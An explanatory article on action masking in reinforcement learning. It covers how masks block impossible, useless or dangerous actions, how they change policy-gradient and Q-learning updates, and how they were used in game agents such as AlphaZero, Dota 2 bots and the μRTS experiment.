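# Action masking in reinforcement learning as a hard constraint on behavior

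## What an action mask is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An action mask removes some of the agent's options before it chooses. Programs that play strategy games use masks to rule out illegal moves, and engineers have adopted them for robots and automated cars, where masks can also block actions that might hurt someone.

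### Background: how an agent chooses and learns

The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

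The agent tries to collect a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

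Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, estimate Q and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly. They repeatedly estimate which small change would raise the expected return and make that change. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs an unnormalized score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum.

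*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO compares the new policy's probability for an action with the old policy's and removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1, so that no single update changes behavior too much. It is an on-policy method, which means it learns from actions the current policy chose. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can also learn from actions chosen by an older version of the agent or a human demonstrator, for example.

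### The mask and the fixed output layer

An action mask is a function m(s, a) that returns 1 if the agent may choose action a in state s and 0 if it may not. Collecting the actions that get a 1 gives the set available in that state:

A(s) = {a : m(s, a) = 1}

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. In theory, one could instead give the agent a shorter list of actions. Most MDP theory assumes the same actions in every state, but *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) points out that this assumption is a convenience, and that the theory can accommodate varying actions with some clumsy notation.

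The network's output layer has a fixed number of neurons, and as Stappert and colleagues note, these cannot be added or removed during training as the available actions change. A fixed size also suits graphics processors, which are fast because they apply one operation to a whole block of numbers at once, and lose that advantage when the block's rows differ in length. According to Reboul and colleagues, practitioners settled early on a table of zeros and ones because multiplying by it leaves the block's shape unchanged.

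Designers therefore give the network a single list of every action that is ever available. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) cites the online battle game Dota 2 as an extreme example, with 1,837,080 entries in its list. In games of that size, an agent drawing from the full list will usually draw an action it cannot take at that moment, and the game has to discard the choice.

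The mask sits between the logits and the softmax. If l(s, a) is the logit of action a, the masked policy is

π(a|s) = m(s, a) · exp(l(s, a)) / Σ_b m(s, b) · exp(l(s, b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. Take three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0. The plain softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose the mask blocks the agent's favorite. Its probability drops to 0 and the other two rise to about 0.73 and 0.27. The balance between those two has not changed, because the mask expresses no preference among the actions it leaves in. An agent that chooses by Q-values can do the equivalent by taking the highest value among the allowed actions. In a policy-gradient agent the mask also alters the gradient from which the network learns.

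Designers can also combine masks. Stappert and colleagues define two ways to do this. One allows an action only if both masks allow it. The other gives one mask priority and applies the second only in states where the first blocks nothing.

### Impossible, useless and dangerous actions

Designers block actions for different reasons. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), a paper on decision support for people, describes the actions that masks exclude as "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe".

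| Ground | Game | Robot arm | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Buying an item without enough gold | Picking up a second part with a full gripper | Moving left from the leftmost lane |
| Useless | Healing a unit that is at full health | Reaching into a bin the arm has just emptied | Changing lanes on an empty road with no turn ahead |
| Dangerous | Stepping onto lava | Swinging through a space that a worker is about to enter | Pulling out in front of a faster car |

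To block an impossible action, a program needs the rules and the current state. For a purchase, it compares the item's price with the gold in hand, without predicting what happens next. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples from dungeon games, such as needing to stand on a staircase to go down it, or needing to be next to a closed door to open it. The program can read these facts directly from the game's internal description, so the agent doesn't have to learn them by trial and error. However, Reboul and colleagues describe a building-design problem in which each action refines the current design, and checking whether the result meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. They write that computing the mask is the main computational bottleneck in some applications.

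Blocking useless actions requires a judgment about the goal. Stappert and colleagues suggest that a manager in an inventory problem may know it is unwise to produce more than twice the previous period's demand. The factory could produce more, but most of the extra wouldn't sell in the next period. The researchers tested masks based on this kind of knowledge in three industrial problems, with mixed results. In a car paint shop, where the agent reorders cars so that the painters change color less often, rule-of-thumb masks gave considerably better policies than no mask. In a peak electricity load problem, where the agent may switch equipment off only a limited number of times, the agent never learned the task without a mask. But they also found that an overly restrictive mask can lead to worse results, because a rule of thumb sometimes forbids the best available action. A mask that correctly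 blocks only impossible actions avoids this risk, because the agent couldn't have taken them anyway.

Dangerous actions are even harder to mask, because the harm may come well after the action. For example, a car is traveling at 20 meters per second toward a stopped truck, and each second the agent chooses whether to hold speed or brake. Braking can slow the car by 8 meters per second every second, so the car needs 25 meters to stop. Holding speed for another second is safe when the truck is 50 meters away, because it leaves 30 meters, but unsafe when the truck is 30 meters away, because it leaves only 10. A mask that checked only for a crash within the next second would allow the action in both cases, and in the second case the car would then crash whatever the agent did.

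A safe action, then, is one after which the system can still avoid every forbidden state, and finding out whether an action is safe means predicting the future. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual recipe. The program computes all the states the system might reach after the action, erring on the side of including too many. It approves the action only if all of those states are acceptable and each of them leaves some way to stay out of trouble until the episode ends. (The approved actions make up the verified-safe set, which may leave out some actions that are in fact safe.)

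All of this needs a model of how the system and its surroundings behave, and errors in the model can make the answer wrong. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 5 meters per second each second, the car needs 40 meters to stop, and holding speed is already a mistake at 50 meters.

Papers use the word "valid" inconsistently. Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as valid only if it is both applicable and safe. The more useful convention is to call an action valid if the rules or physics permit it in the current state, whether or not it is wise or safe. Pulling out in front of a faster car is valid in this sense, so a mask that blocks every invalid action can still allow very dangerous ones.

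### Hard and soft constraints

A mask is a hard constraint. A blocked action has zero probability whatever reward it might bring, because the formula multiplies its score by zero.

The common alternative is a penalty, a negative reward that the agent receives for doing something it should not. A penalty is a soft constraint, since a larger reward can outweigh it. If a shortcut across a flower bed earns 10 points and trampling the flowers carries a penalty of 5, an agent that maximizes return will trample the flowers. Sometimes the designer wants this. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of game-like tests for safe reinforcement learning, the soft version of one game lets the agent step onto lava to collect items, though it loses some health. In the "hard" version, touching lava ends the episode at once. The agent can still step onto the lava, so even this is a severe consequence rather than a hard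 constraint of the kind a mask imposes.

A very large penalty can only approximate a mask. *VAM* (2026), a paper on masking in chess, notes that as the penalty for choosing outside the mask goes to infinity, the best policy gives those choices zero probability, just as a hard mask does. But real training runs use finite penalties, and large ones can make the gradient estimates noisier and the agent overly cautious, according to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimization. A softmax over finite logits also gives every action some positive probability, so training with a penalty can reduce the probability of a bad action but never make it exactly zero. And the agent typically has to try the bad action to learn about the penalty.

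A more refined approach measures safety separately from reward. The designer assigns a cost to unwanted events and seeks the highest return that keeps the expected cost within a budget. Most work on safe reinforcement learning takes this form, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) observes, and it tolerates violations as long as they are rare enough on average. In an exercise from Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy earns a return of 90 at a cost of 12, another earns 70 at a cost of 5, and the budget is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy. The constrained version must select the second, even though it still incurs some cost. Bista also warns that the usual algorithms for this problem, which adjust the size of the penalty as they run, can violate the constraint before the penalty settles.

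How much this matters in practice varies by task, but the gap can be large. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, the main method overrode any action that failed a one-step-ahead safety check. A comparison method used the same check but only penalized failures, and on a simulated quadrotor drone it committed violations up to 35.40% of the time. The override had none. That zero follows from the design and says little about what the agent had learned, so the penalty's figure is the informative one. (An override steps in after the agent has chosen, so it is not a mask, but it is hard in the same way.)

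*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, and soft constraints where the constraint expresses a preference or the system can recover from a violation. Hard constraints need accurate models and make the system somewhat more cautious than necessary.

### Almost zero

Many programs replace the logit of each blocked action with a very negative number before applying the softmax, rather than multiplying by zero. Huang and Ontañón give −100,000,000 as an example and call the resulting probability "virtually zero". The true probability is a decimal point followed by more than 43 million zeros, which the computer rounds to zero. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which applies masks to factory scheduling, follows the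 same practice.

If the programmer sets a blocked action's logit to a number that isn't negative enough, the action can still be chosen. Suppose three allowed actions each have a logit of 1 and the blocked action's logit is set to −10. The blocked action then comes up about once in 180,000 choices. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would take it roughly every five hours.

Setting the logits of forbidden actions to a large negative number fails when the mask blocks every action in a state. All the logits are then equally negative, and because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, it gives every forbidden action the same probability. The agent then picks one at random. If the mask instead sets the probabilities to exactly zero, normalizing them divides zero by zero, and the result is undefined. A designer who wants a hard constraint therefore has to provide a fallback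 action, such as full braking, for states where the mask blocks every other action.

Once those details are handled, the agent will not choose an action that the mask blocks. This keeps the car away from the truck only if the mask blocks the right actions, which depend on the distance to the truck, the state of the road and the strength of the brakes.

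## How masking changes the learning update

A policy-gradient agent learns from the probabilities of its own actions, so a mask that changes those probabilities also changes what it learns. Game-playing programs had used masks for some years when Huang and Ontañón looked for a published justification and found none. They then provided one, starting from a very small example.

### A four-action example

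To estimate the policy gradient, the program takes each action the agent chose, finds the direction in which changing the network's parameters θ would most increase the logarithm of that action's probability, and multiplies it by the return that followed. In symbols,

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) · G_t ]

where J is the expected return, G_t is the return from step t onward, and E stands for the average over many episodes.

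With a softmax, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to that action's logit is 1 minus the action's probability. With respect to any other action's logit, it is minus that other action's probability. These entries sum to zero, so the gradient raises the chosen action's logit by as much as it lowers the others combined.

In Huang and Ontañón's example, the agent makes a single decision among four actions and earns a reward of 1 whichever it picks. The policy's only parameters are four logits, all equal to 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. If the agent picks the first action, the gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25].

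Now suppose the third action is invalid and the mask blocks it. The other three actions each have a probability of 0.33. If the agent again picks the first, the gradient is [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The third entry is zero because the program has overwritten that logit with a large negative constant, so changing the original logit has no effect.

A blocked action therefore gets no direct feedback. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* points out that, after training, the network may well give a blocked action a higher logit than a poor but allowed one. This can happen because when an allowed action turns out worse than expected, the update lowers its logit and leaves the blocked action's logit unchanged. In a large network, the blocked action's logit can also drift, because it depends on layers that the other actions' updates alter. The blocked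 action's logit has no effect on behavior as long as the mask is applied.

### Why the masked gradient is correct

Huang and Ontañón state in Proposition 1 that the gradient computed from the masked probabilities is the true policy gradient of the masked policy. The policy gradient formula therefore still applies, even though the mask comes from outside the network.

The policy gradient theorem, which justifies the formula, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged (slope 1) or replaces it with a constant (slope 0). Both operations are differentiable, as is the softmax that follows, so the masked policy is differentiable and the theorem applies to it. The mask may treat the same logit differently in another state, but this doesn't affect differentiability, because the derivative measures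 the effect of changing the parameters while the state stays fixed.

The one condition is that the mask must not depend on the policy's parameters, as stated in *ZeroCode* (2026), a paper that uses masked PPO to construct error-correcting codes. A mask computed from the rules of a game meets this condition, but a mask that blocks the actions the network currently rates lowest does not, because a tiny change in the parameters can change which actions are blocked and make the probabilities jump.

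The proposition does not establish whether masking speeds up learning. As Zabounidis and colleagues observe, the existing theory showed only that the gradient is correct and left open why agents do so badly without a mask. The proposition also does not establish whether the mask blocks the right actions. A correct gradient improves the policy only within the set of policies the mask permits, and the best policy may lie outside that set. Suppose that in the four-action example the third action earns 10 and the mask blocks it by mistake. The gradient is still correct for the masked policy, but it is zero on average because the three remaining actions all earn 1. The agent will keep earning 1 for as long as the mask stays in place.

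### Naive masking

If a programmer applies the mask in the code that chooses actions but not in the code that updates the network, the agent samples from the masked policy while the program computes the gradient from the unmasked one. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. The agent never takes a blocked action, so its behavior appears correct.

The gradient, however, belongs to a policy that the agent isn't following. The example shows the effect most clearly in the average over all the actions the agent might pick:

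| Method | Sampling probabilities | Gradient if the agent picks the first action | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | [0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25] | [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| Mask | [0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33] | [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33] | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| Naive masking | [0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33] | [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] | [0.08, 0.08, −0.25, 0.08] |

Every action in the example earns the same reward, so there is nothing to learn and the average gradient should be zero. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) shows that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero when the actions come from the same distribution that the program differentiates. Naive masking doesn't meet this condition, so it keeps pushing down the third action, which the agent has never tried. If every reward were −1 instead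 of 1, it would push the third action up.

The naive gradient with respect to the logits differs from the correct one by π_m − π times the return, where π is the unmasked policy and π_m is the masked one. The factor π_m − π is the same for every action the agent can pick, so the average error in a state is π_m − π times the average return.

Most policy-gradient programs subtract a baseline from the return, usually an estimate of the expected return from that state. The difference is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse than expected the action turned out. If the baseline were perfect, the average advantage in each state would be zero and the naive gradient would be right on average. But the program has to learn its baseline, which can be far off, especially early in training.

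The best measurements of this error come from language models. A language model picks its next token (a word or part of a word) from a list of many thousands, and programs often let it choose only among the few most likely, which acts as a mask. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) studies what happens when the update ignores this mask. In the paper's main setup, the model could choose among at most 20 tokens, which held about 99% of the probability on average, so the mask removed very little of it.

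The naive update still did considerable damage. A model with 9 billion parameters solved 78.7% of held-out math problems before ten more steps of training. Training with the naive update lowered its accuracy to 75.3%, while an update that used the same restricted list as the sampling raised it to 84.2%. Some of that gain may be recovery, since the starting model had already gone through 20 steps of naive training. In longer runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, one naive setup drove accuracy to zero by step 50, while the version that applied the restriction in both sampling and the update reached 69.2% at step 100. The direction of the error also matched the formula, with the model's choices becoming less varied when the average advantage was positive and more varied when it was negative.

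These masks depend on the network's own probabilities rather than the rules of a game, so the numbers don't apply directly to game masks. But a game mask often removes far more than 1% of the probability, which widens the gap between π_m and π. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy-game experiment, naive masking often scored well but made PPO's policy change much more sharply from one update to the next.

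Importance weighting, the standard way to learn about one policy from another policy's actions, does not remove this error. It multiplies each sample by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken. In the four-action example, this ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.33, or 0.75, for every allowed action, so the weights shrink the error by a quarter and leave its direction unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that exact weights left 98% of the effect in place. They also showed that no other weighting of the sampled tokens would remove it, because the unmasked policy gives some probability to blocked actions and there are no samples of those actions to weight.

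*Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on training language models with slightly outdated data, describes two ways to avoid the problem. One is to store the mask and apply it again inside the softmax during the update. The other is to turn off the restriction when sampling, as the paper's experiments do. An agent whose mask blocks illegal or dangerous moves needs that mask during sampling, so it has to use the first method.

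### Getting it right in PPO

PPO needs very few changes to work with a mask. According to *ZeroCode*, the masked policy can replace the ordinary one without changing the objective. Every probability in the program must then come from the masked policy, and several are easy to miss.

The most important quantity that masking affects is the ratio of new to old action probability, which PPO uses to limit each update. PPO gathers a batch of experience, often thousands of steps, and goes over it several times, recomputing the new probability each time. Each recomputation needs the mask that applied when the agent chose the action, so the program should save that mask with the state, action and reward. If the program fetches a mask from the environment during the update instead, it will get the mask for the environment's current state.

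Suppose the program omits the mask during the update in the four-action example. It recorded a probability of 0.33 when the agent acted, and now computes 0.25 for the same action. The ratio is 0.75, although the network hasn't changed. PPO commonly limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, the setting Huang and Ontañón used. At 0.75, the program treats the policy as having already moved too far from this action, so if the action turned out worse than expected, the agent learns nothing from it. Repeated passes can also magnify the bias of naive masking. When Wang and colleagues made four PPO updates per batch instead of one, the effect of the mismatch grew about sevenfold.

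Most PPO programs also reward the policy for its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, to keep the agent from settling on one action too early. The program should compute entropy over the allowed actions only. In the example, the entropy is ln 3 (about 1.10) with the mask and ln 4 (about 1.39) without it. The difference matters more when the mask leaves only one action, because the entropy is then zero and the bonus should have no effect. An unmasked bonus would still push all the logits closer together, and since the network shares its layers across states, this could disturb its decisions in other states. If the program sets blocked logits to minus infinity, the entropy formula multiplies zero by minus infinity, which computers evaluate as "not a number", and one such value can ruin the whole network at the next update. Using a large negative finite number instead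 avoids this.

Stable-Baselines3's open-source *Maskable PPO* handles much of this by fetching the masks from the environment and using them in learning. According to its documentation, however, masks are "manual and optional outside of learning", so whoever runs the trained agent has to supply a mask with every decision and use special evaluation functions to test it properly. Because the trained network doesn't contain the constraint, deploying the agent without a mask meant for safety removes the safety measure, possibly without an error message.

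### Actions with several parts

In many tasks a single action consists of several choices. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, an action has eight components, including the unit, the type of action and the direction. On a 24-by-24 map, they counted about 3 billion combinations, far too many to give each its own output. They therefore gave each component its own softmax, which requires only 1,188 logits in total. The probability of the whole action is the product of the components' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the same gradient formula applies.

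Each component then needs its own mask, and separate masks can't express every rule. For example, a car agent might choose a speed, slow or fast, and a steering command, straight or sharp, where only turning sharply at high speed is dangerous. The speed mask has to allow "fast" so the car can drive fast in a straight line, and the steering mask has to allow "sharp" so it can turn sharply at low speed. Together, the masks also allow the dangerous combination. To exclude it, the designer has to ban either high speed or sharp turns, which also removes a safe combination.

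One remedy is to make the choices in order. The agent first picks its speed, the program computes a steering mask for that speed, and then the agent picks its steering. This can express any joint rule as long as each first choice leaves at least one permitted second choice, but it takes more computation, and the program must store the steering mask it used. Another remedy is to give every combination its own logit, which works for four combinations but not for 3 billion. Huang and Ontañón instead masked only two of the eight components, the unit that acts and the unit it attacks, and noted that the agent could still produce invalid actions by choosing the wrong parameters for the others. Continuous actions, such as an exact steering angle, have no list of logits to mask and need different gradients.

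### Masking in Q-learning

A Q-learning agent has no action probabilities to correct, but it still needs the mask in two places. The first is the choice of action, including the random moves that Q-learning agents commonly make to explore, say in 10% of decisions. If these random moves ignore the mask and half the actions are blocked, the agent will choose a blocked action in one decision in 20 on average.

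The other place is the update. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent adjusts its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is taken over the actions b available in s′. The part in square brackets is the target, which is "bootstrapped", meaning it uses the agent's own estimate of what comes next.

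Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. In the next state, two allowed actions have estimated values of 2 and 5, and a blocked action has an estimate of 9. With the mask, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Without it, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The 9 may come only from the network's initial weights, and because the agent never takes the blocked action, it gets no experience that would correct the estimate. Further updates then carry the error back to the values of earlier states.

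Leaving the mask out of the learning target can lead an agent to choose badly even when every value estimate is accurate. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle et al., 2020) proves this with a small decision tree. The agent first chooses between two branches. The upper branch offers a return of 3 through an unsafe state or a return of 1 by a safe route. The lower branch is safe and returns 2. An agent that learned without the mask correctly values the upper branch at 3 and chooses it. The mask then blocks the unsafe route, leaving a return of only 1. If the target includes the mask during learning, the agent values the upper branch at 1, so it takes the lower branch and gets 2. Adding a mask to a Q-learning agent only after training can therefore keep it safe but leave it with a poor plan, because its values still count actions that the mask blocks.

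The Q-learning update needs the mask for the next state, whereas PPO needs the mask for the state in which the agent acted. Kalweit and colleagues' algorithm computes the set of safe actions for each stored next state before taking the maximum. If no action is safe, the maximum is undefined, so the program also needs a value for the fallback action.

#### Does masked Q-learning converge?

A classic result guarantees that tabular Q-learning, which stores one estimate for each state and action, converges to the correct values. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen et al., 2018) extends this result to problems where the available actions vary at random from one visit to the next, as in online advertising, where an ad may drop out because its campaign has run out of money. If the update takes the maximum over the actions that were actually available, the estimates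 converge with probability 1 to the optimal values. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the agent keeps trying every state and action with suitably shrinking learning rates, that at least one action is always available, and that the chance of an action being available depends only on the current state. A fixed mask is the special case in which that chance is always 0 or 1.

They also give an example of what an agent loses by ignoring availability. In the first state, the agent can stay or go, and either action gives a reward of 0.5. Going leads to a second state with two actions that return to the first. One is always available and gives no reward, while the other gives a reward of 1 but is only sometimes available. An agent that assumes the better action is always available expects to average 0.75 per step by going back and forth. If that action is available on only 20% of visits,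 the true average is 0.35, less than the 0.5 the agent would get by staying. Masked learning avoids this mistake because its target reflects how often the better action was unavailable. This requires training data that records which actions were available at each step.

In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) also prove a convergence theorem, but their mask applies to rewards rather than actions. It multiplies separate parts of the reward by weights, and a weight of zero removes that part from the agent's calculations. They used it to discourage lying in the bluffing card game Coup by removing or reversing the reward for a successful lie. The agent could still lie whenever that helped it win. Zabounidis and colleagues cite the theorem as a result about masking in value-based learning, but it doesn't show that Q-learning converges with an action mask.

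The guarantee for tables doesn't extend to neural networks, where changing one estimate changes others. Q-learning can already diverge in that setting without a mask, and Chandak and colleagues found a case where the mask itself causes the divergence. Their example has two states and two actions, "left" and "right", with all rewards zero, so every correct value is zero. The agent stores one number per action and uses double that number as the action's value in the second state. It starts with −2 for "left" and −5 for "right". It then learns repeatedly from a single event in which it went right, arrived in the second state and found "left" unavailable. The masked target is therefore the value of "right" in that state, which is −10. Moving the estimate for "right" toward the target lowers the target further, so both fall without limit. An unmasked update would use the value of "left", which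 is −4, and the estimate would settle there, although the correct value is zero.

The example is contrived, since it has no discounting and repeats one event forever. In response, Chandak and colleagues propose a policy-gradient method for randomly varying actions. They prove that its gradient shrinks to zero under standard assumptions, even with a neural network, so the policy eventually stops improving, though not necessarily at the best policy. In their tests, masked Q-learning did slightly better than this method on a San Francisco route-finding task, where it could use a table. On a simulated product-recommendation task that ruled out a table, it leveled off early at a worse policy than the policy-gradient method found. However, Boutilier and colleagues report success using masked Q-learning with deep networks on commercial-scale advertising and recommendation problems.

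## Masks and penalties compared in games

Researchers adopted masking early in games because a game's rules determine exactly which actions are valid, and the game program has to check them anyway. StarCraft II, in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, displays a panel of the commands available to the selected units. The research interface that *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced gives the agent the same list at every step. A mask built from that list is exact and takes almost no computation.

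Games also have far more actions than any one position allows. The chess program AlphaZero chooses from a list of 4,672 moves, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). White has only 20 legal moves at the start of a game, so an untrained agent picking at random would choose an illegal move more than 99% of the time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent from the AI company DeepMind, faced about 10^26 choices at each step.

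### Masks in well-known game agents

AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. Before each move, it builds a search tree that starts from the current position (the root) and branches into positions that might follow. A simulator that knows the rules supplies the legal moves at each position in the tree, so AlphaZero masks illegal moves in possible future positions as well as in the current one.

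MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plans with a learned model of the game instead of a simulator. It can therefore mask illegal moves only at the root of the search tree, where the real game provides the list of legal moves, and it uses no mask deeper in the tree. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), this works because the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games.

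MuZero learns the rules imperfectly. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined its search in Gomoku, a board game in which players try to line up five stones. Some branches of the search placed a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after the game had ended. MuZero still played at a superhuman level, and its value estimates stayed accurate for up to 10 steps past the end of the game. Illegal moves inside the search tree waste some computation but do no other direct harm, because MuZero only simulates them. The move it plays comes from the root, where the mask applies.

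In StarCraft II, an action consists of a command and its arguments, such as a point on the screen. The first agents built for the 2017 interface, which has about 300 commands, masked only the command. An agent with no unit selected couldn't choose "move", but an agent with a unit selected could still send it to a pointless location. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an agent modeled on AlphaStar, extended masks to several parts of the action. When the agent has selected a Zergling, a unit that can't construct buildings, the mask removes the build commands. Simpler masks remain in use. In *Two-Bridge* (2026), a set of StarCraft II test scenarios, the agent can choose "attack" only when enemies are present and "move" only when it has living units.

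OpenAI's agent for Dota 2 also used a partial mask. It had 1,837,080 possible actions, the product of 30 main actions, 4 possible delays, 189 units to target and 81 positions around a target. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes simple filters that check, for example, whether a valid target is nearby or whether a spell is still recharging. In two games against the professional team OG, the filters left an average of 8.1 main actions per step. Counting the delays and targets, each of the agent's characters still had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions on average. Some of the remaining targets were invalid, and choosing one had no effect.

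*Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the mask itself contributed, which the results for the agents above don't show. It studied the mobile game Honor of Kings, in which two players each control a hero. The mask removed moves into obstacles, skills that were still recharging, actions that an enemy's skill had disabled, and actions that a particular hero or item didn't allow. A basic version of the agent was trained with and without the mask. The masked version converged in 65 hours instead of 80 and won 50.5% of its games against the unmasked one.

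The mask therefore cut training time by about a fifth without making the agent stronger. This mattered because training one hero took 48 graphics processors and 18,000 processor cores. A component that helped the agent choose its targets raised the win rate against the basic version to 75% but lengthened training to 90 hours. The test covered only one hero. The unmasked agent evidently trained long enough to make up for the invalid actions it tried.

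### The μRTS experiment

Huang and Ontañón tested what happens when training is short and the share of invalid actions grows. They used μRTS, a small strategy game built for research, in which the agent had a base and a worker. The agent earns 1 point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to the base. A return of 40 therefore means 20 complete trips. Each episode lasts at most 200 steps.

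The maps ranged from 4×4 to 24×24 squares. To give an order, the agent first picks the square of the unit it wants to command, so a larger map adds wrong squares while the number of useful units stays at two. Huang and Ontañón trained each agent with PPO for 500,000 steps and ran every setup with four random seeds. They compared a correct mask, naive masking, and penalties of 0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1 for each invalid action. With a penalty of 0, an invalid action only wastes a step.

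The table gives the average return at the end of training. The percentages in parentheses are the share of training completed before the recent average reached 40.

| Method | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40 (8.67%) | 40 (11.13%) | 40 (11.47%) | 40 (18.38%) |
| Naive masking | 59.61 (11.74%) | 40 (13.97%) | 40 (30.59%) | 38.5 (49.14%) |
| Penalty 0 | 30.25 (36.00%) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
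| Penalty −0.01 | 40 (14.32%) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty −0.1 | 30 (50.94%) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The masked agents reached 40 on every map. On the 10×10 map and larger ones, no penalty setting averaged more than 1.

#### Why the penalties failed

On the smallest map, an agent that picks squares at random has a 2/16 chance of finding one of its two units at each step, so it finds one about 25 times in a 200-step episode. On the largest map, the chance is 2/576, so it finds one less than once per episode on average.

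The agent must choose an action as well as a unit. Suppose the worker on the largest map is next to a resource. To harvest it, the agent must pick the worker's square out of 576, "harvest" out of 6 action types, and the right direction out of 4. A random choice has a 1 in 13,824 chance of getting all three right. With the mask, the agent picks between 2 units instead of 576 squares, which raises the chance to 1 in 48.

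The measured times follow the same pattern. On every map, masked agents earned their first point after 0.05% to 0.08% of training, or 250 to 400 steps. On the 10×10 map, agents with a penalty of −1 took 3.43%, or about 17,000 steps. (Huang and Ontañón's text gives this figure for the −0.01 penalty, but their results table lists 1.57% for that penalty.) The delay didn't grow steadily with map size. On the 16×16 map, the penalized agents needed only about 2,200 steps, fewer than on the 10×10 map. Each setup had only four runs, so luck probably played a part.

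Those 16×16 agents scored their first point with more than 99% of their training left, but they never learned to harvest. A single lucky harvest changes the policy only slightly, and the next one may be thousands of steps away. Until then, a penalized agent gets feedback on nearly every step, all of it about invalid actions.

By the end of training on the 10×10 map, agents with any of the three negative penalties had learned to almost never choose an invalid unit, yet they averaged at most half a point. An agent can avoid every penalty by selecting its base and ordering it to do nothing, which is much easier to discover than harvesting. Huang and Ontañón concluded that the −1 penalty discouraged exploration, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the agents with a penalty of 0 did no better. On the largest map, those agents were still choosing an invalid unit in about 198 of 200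 steps when training ended.

#### Naive masking on larger maps

Naive masking improves the agent's odds of finding a reward as much as correct masking does, and agents trained with either method earned their first point at about the same time. After that, the naively masked agents learned more slowly as the maps grew. On the 24×24 map, they needed 49% of training to reach a return of 40, while correctly masked agents needed 18%. This fits the formula for the naive gradient's error, in which the error grows with the gap between the masked and unmasked policies. On the largest map, the mask initially removes more than 99% of the probability from the choice of unit.

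Huang and Ontañón also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between successive policies, which reflects how much each update changes the action probabilities. It was far higher for naive masking than for any other method, and they warned that such abrupt changes might hurt performance on harder tasks. The harm was limited on this task, and naive masking had the best score on the smallest map, 59.61, because one or more of its agents learned to cross the map and harvest the resources on the other side.

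#### How far the result extends

The experiment covered one simple task with no fighting. The mask applied to only two of the eight components of an action, though these two accounted for nearly all the growth in the number of actions. The experiment doesn't show that penalties would fail with much longer training, or with extra rewards for intermediate steps such as moving toward a resource.

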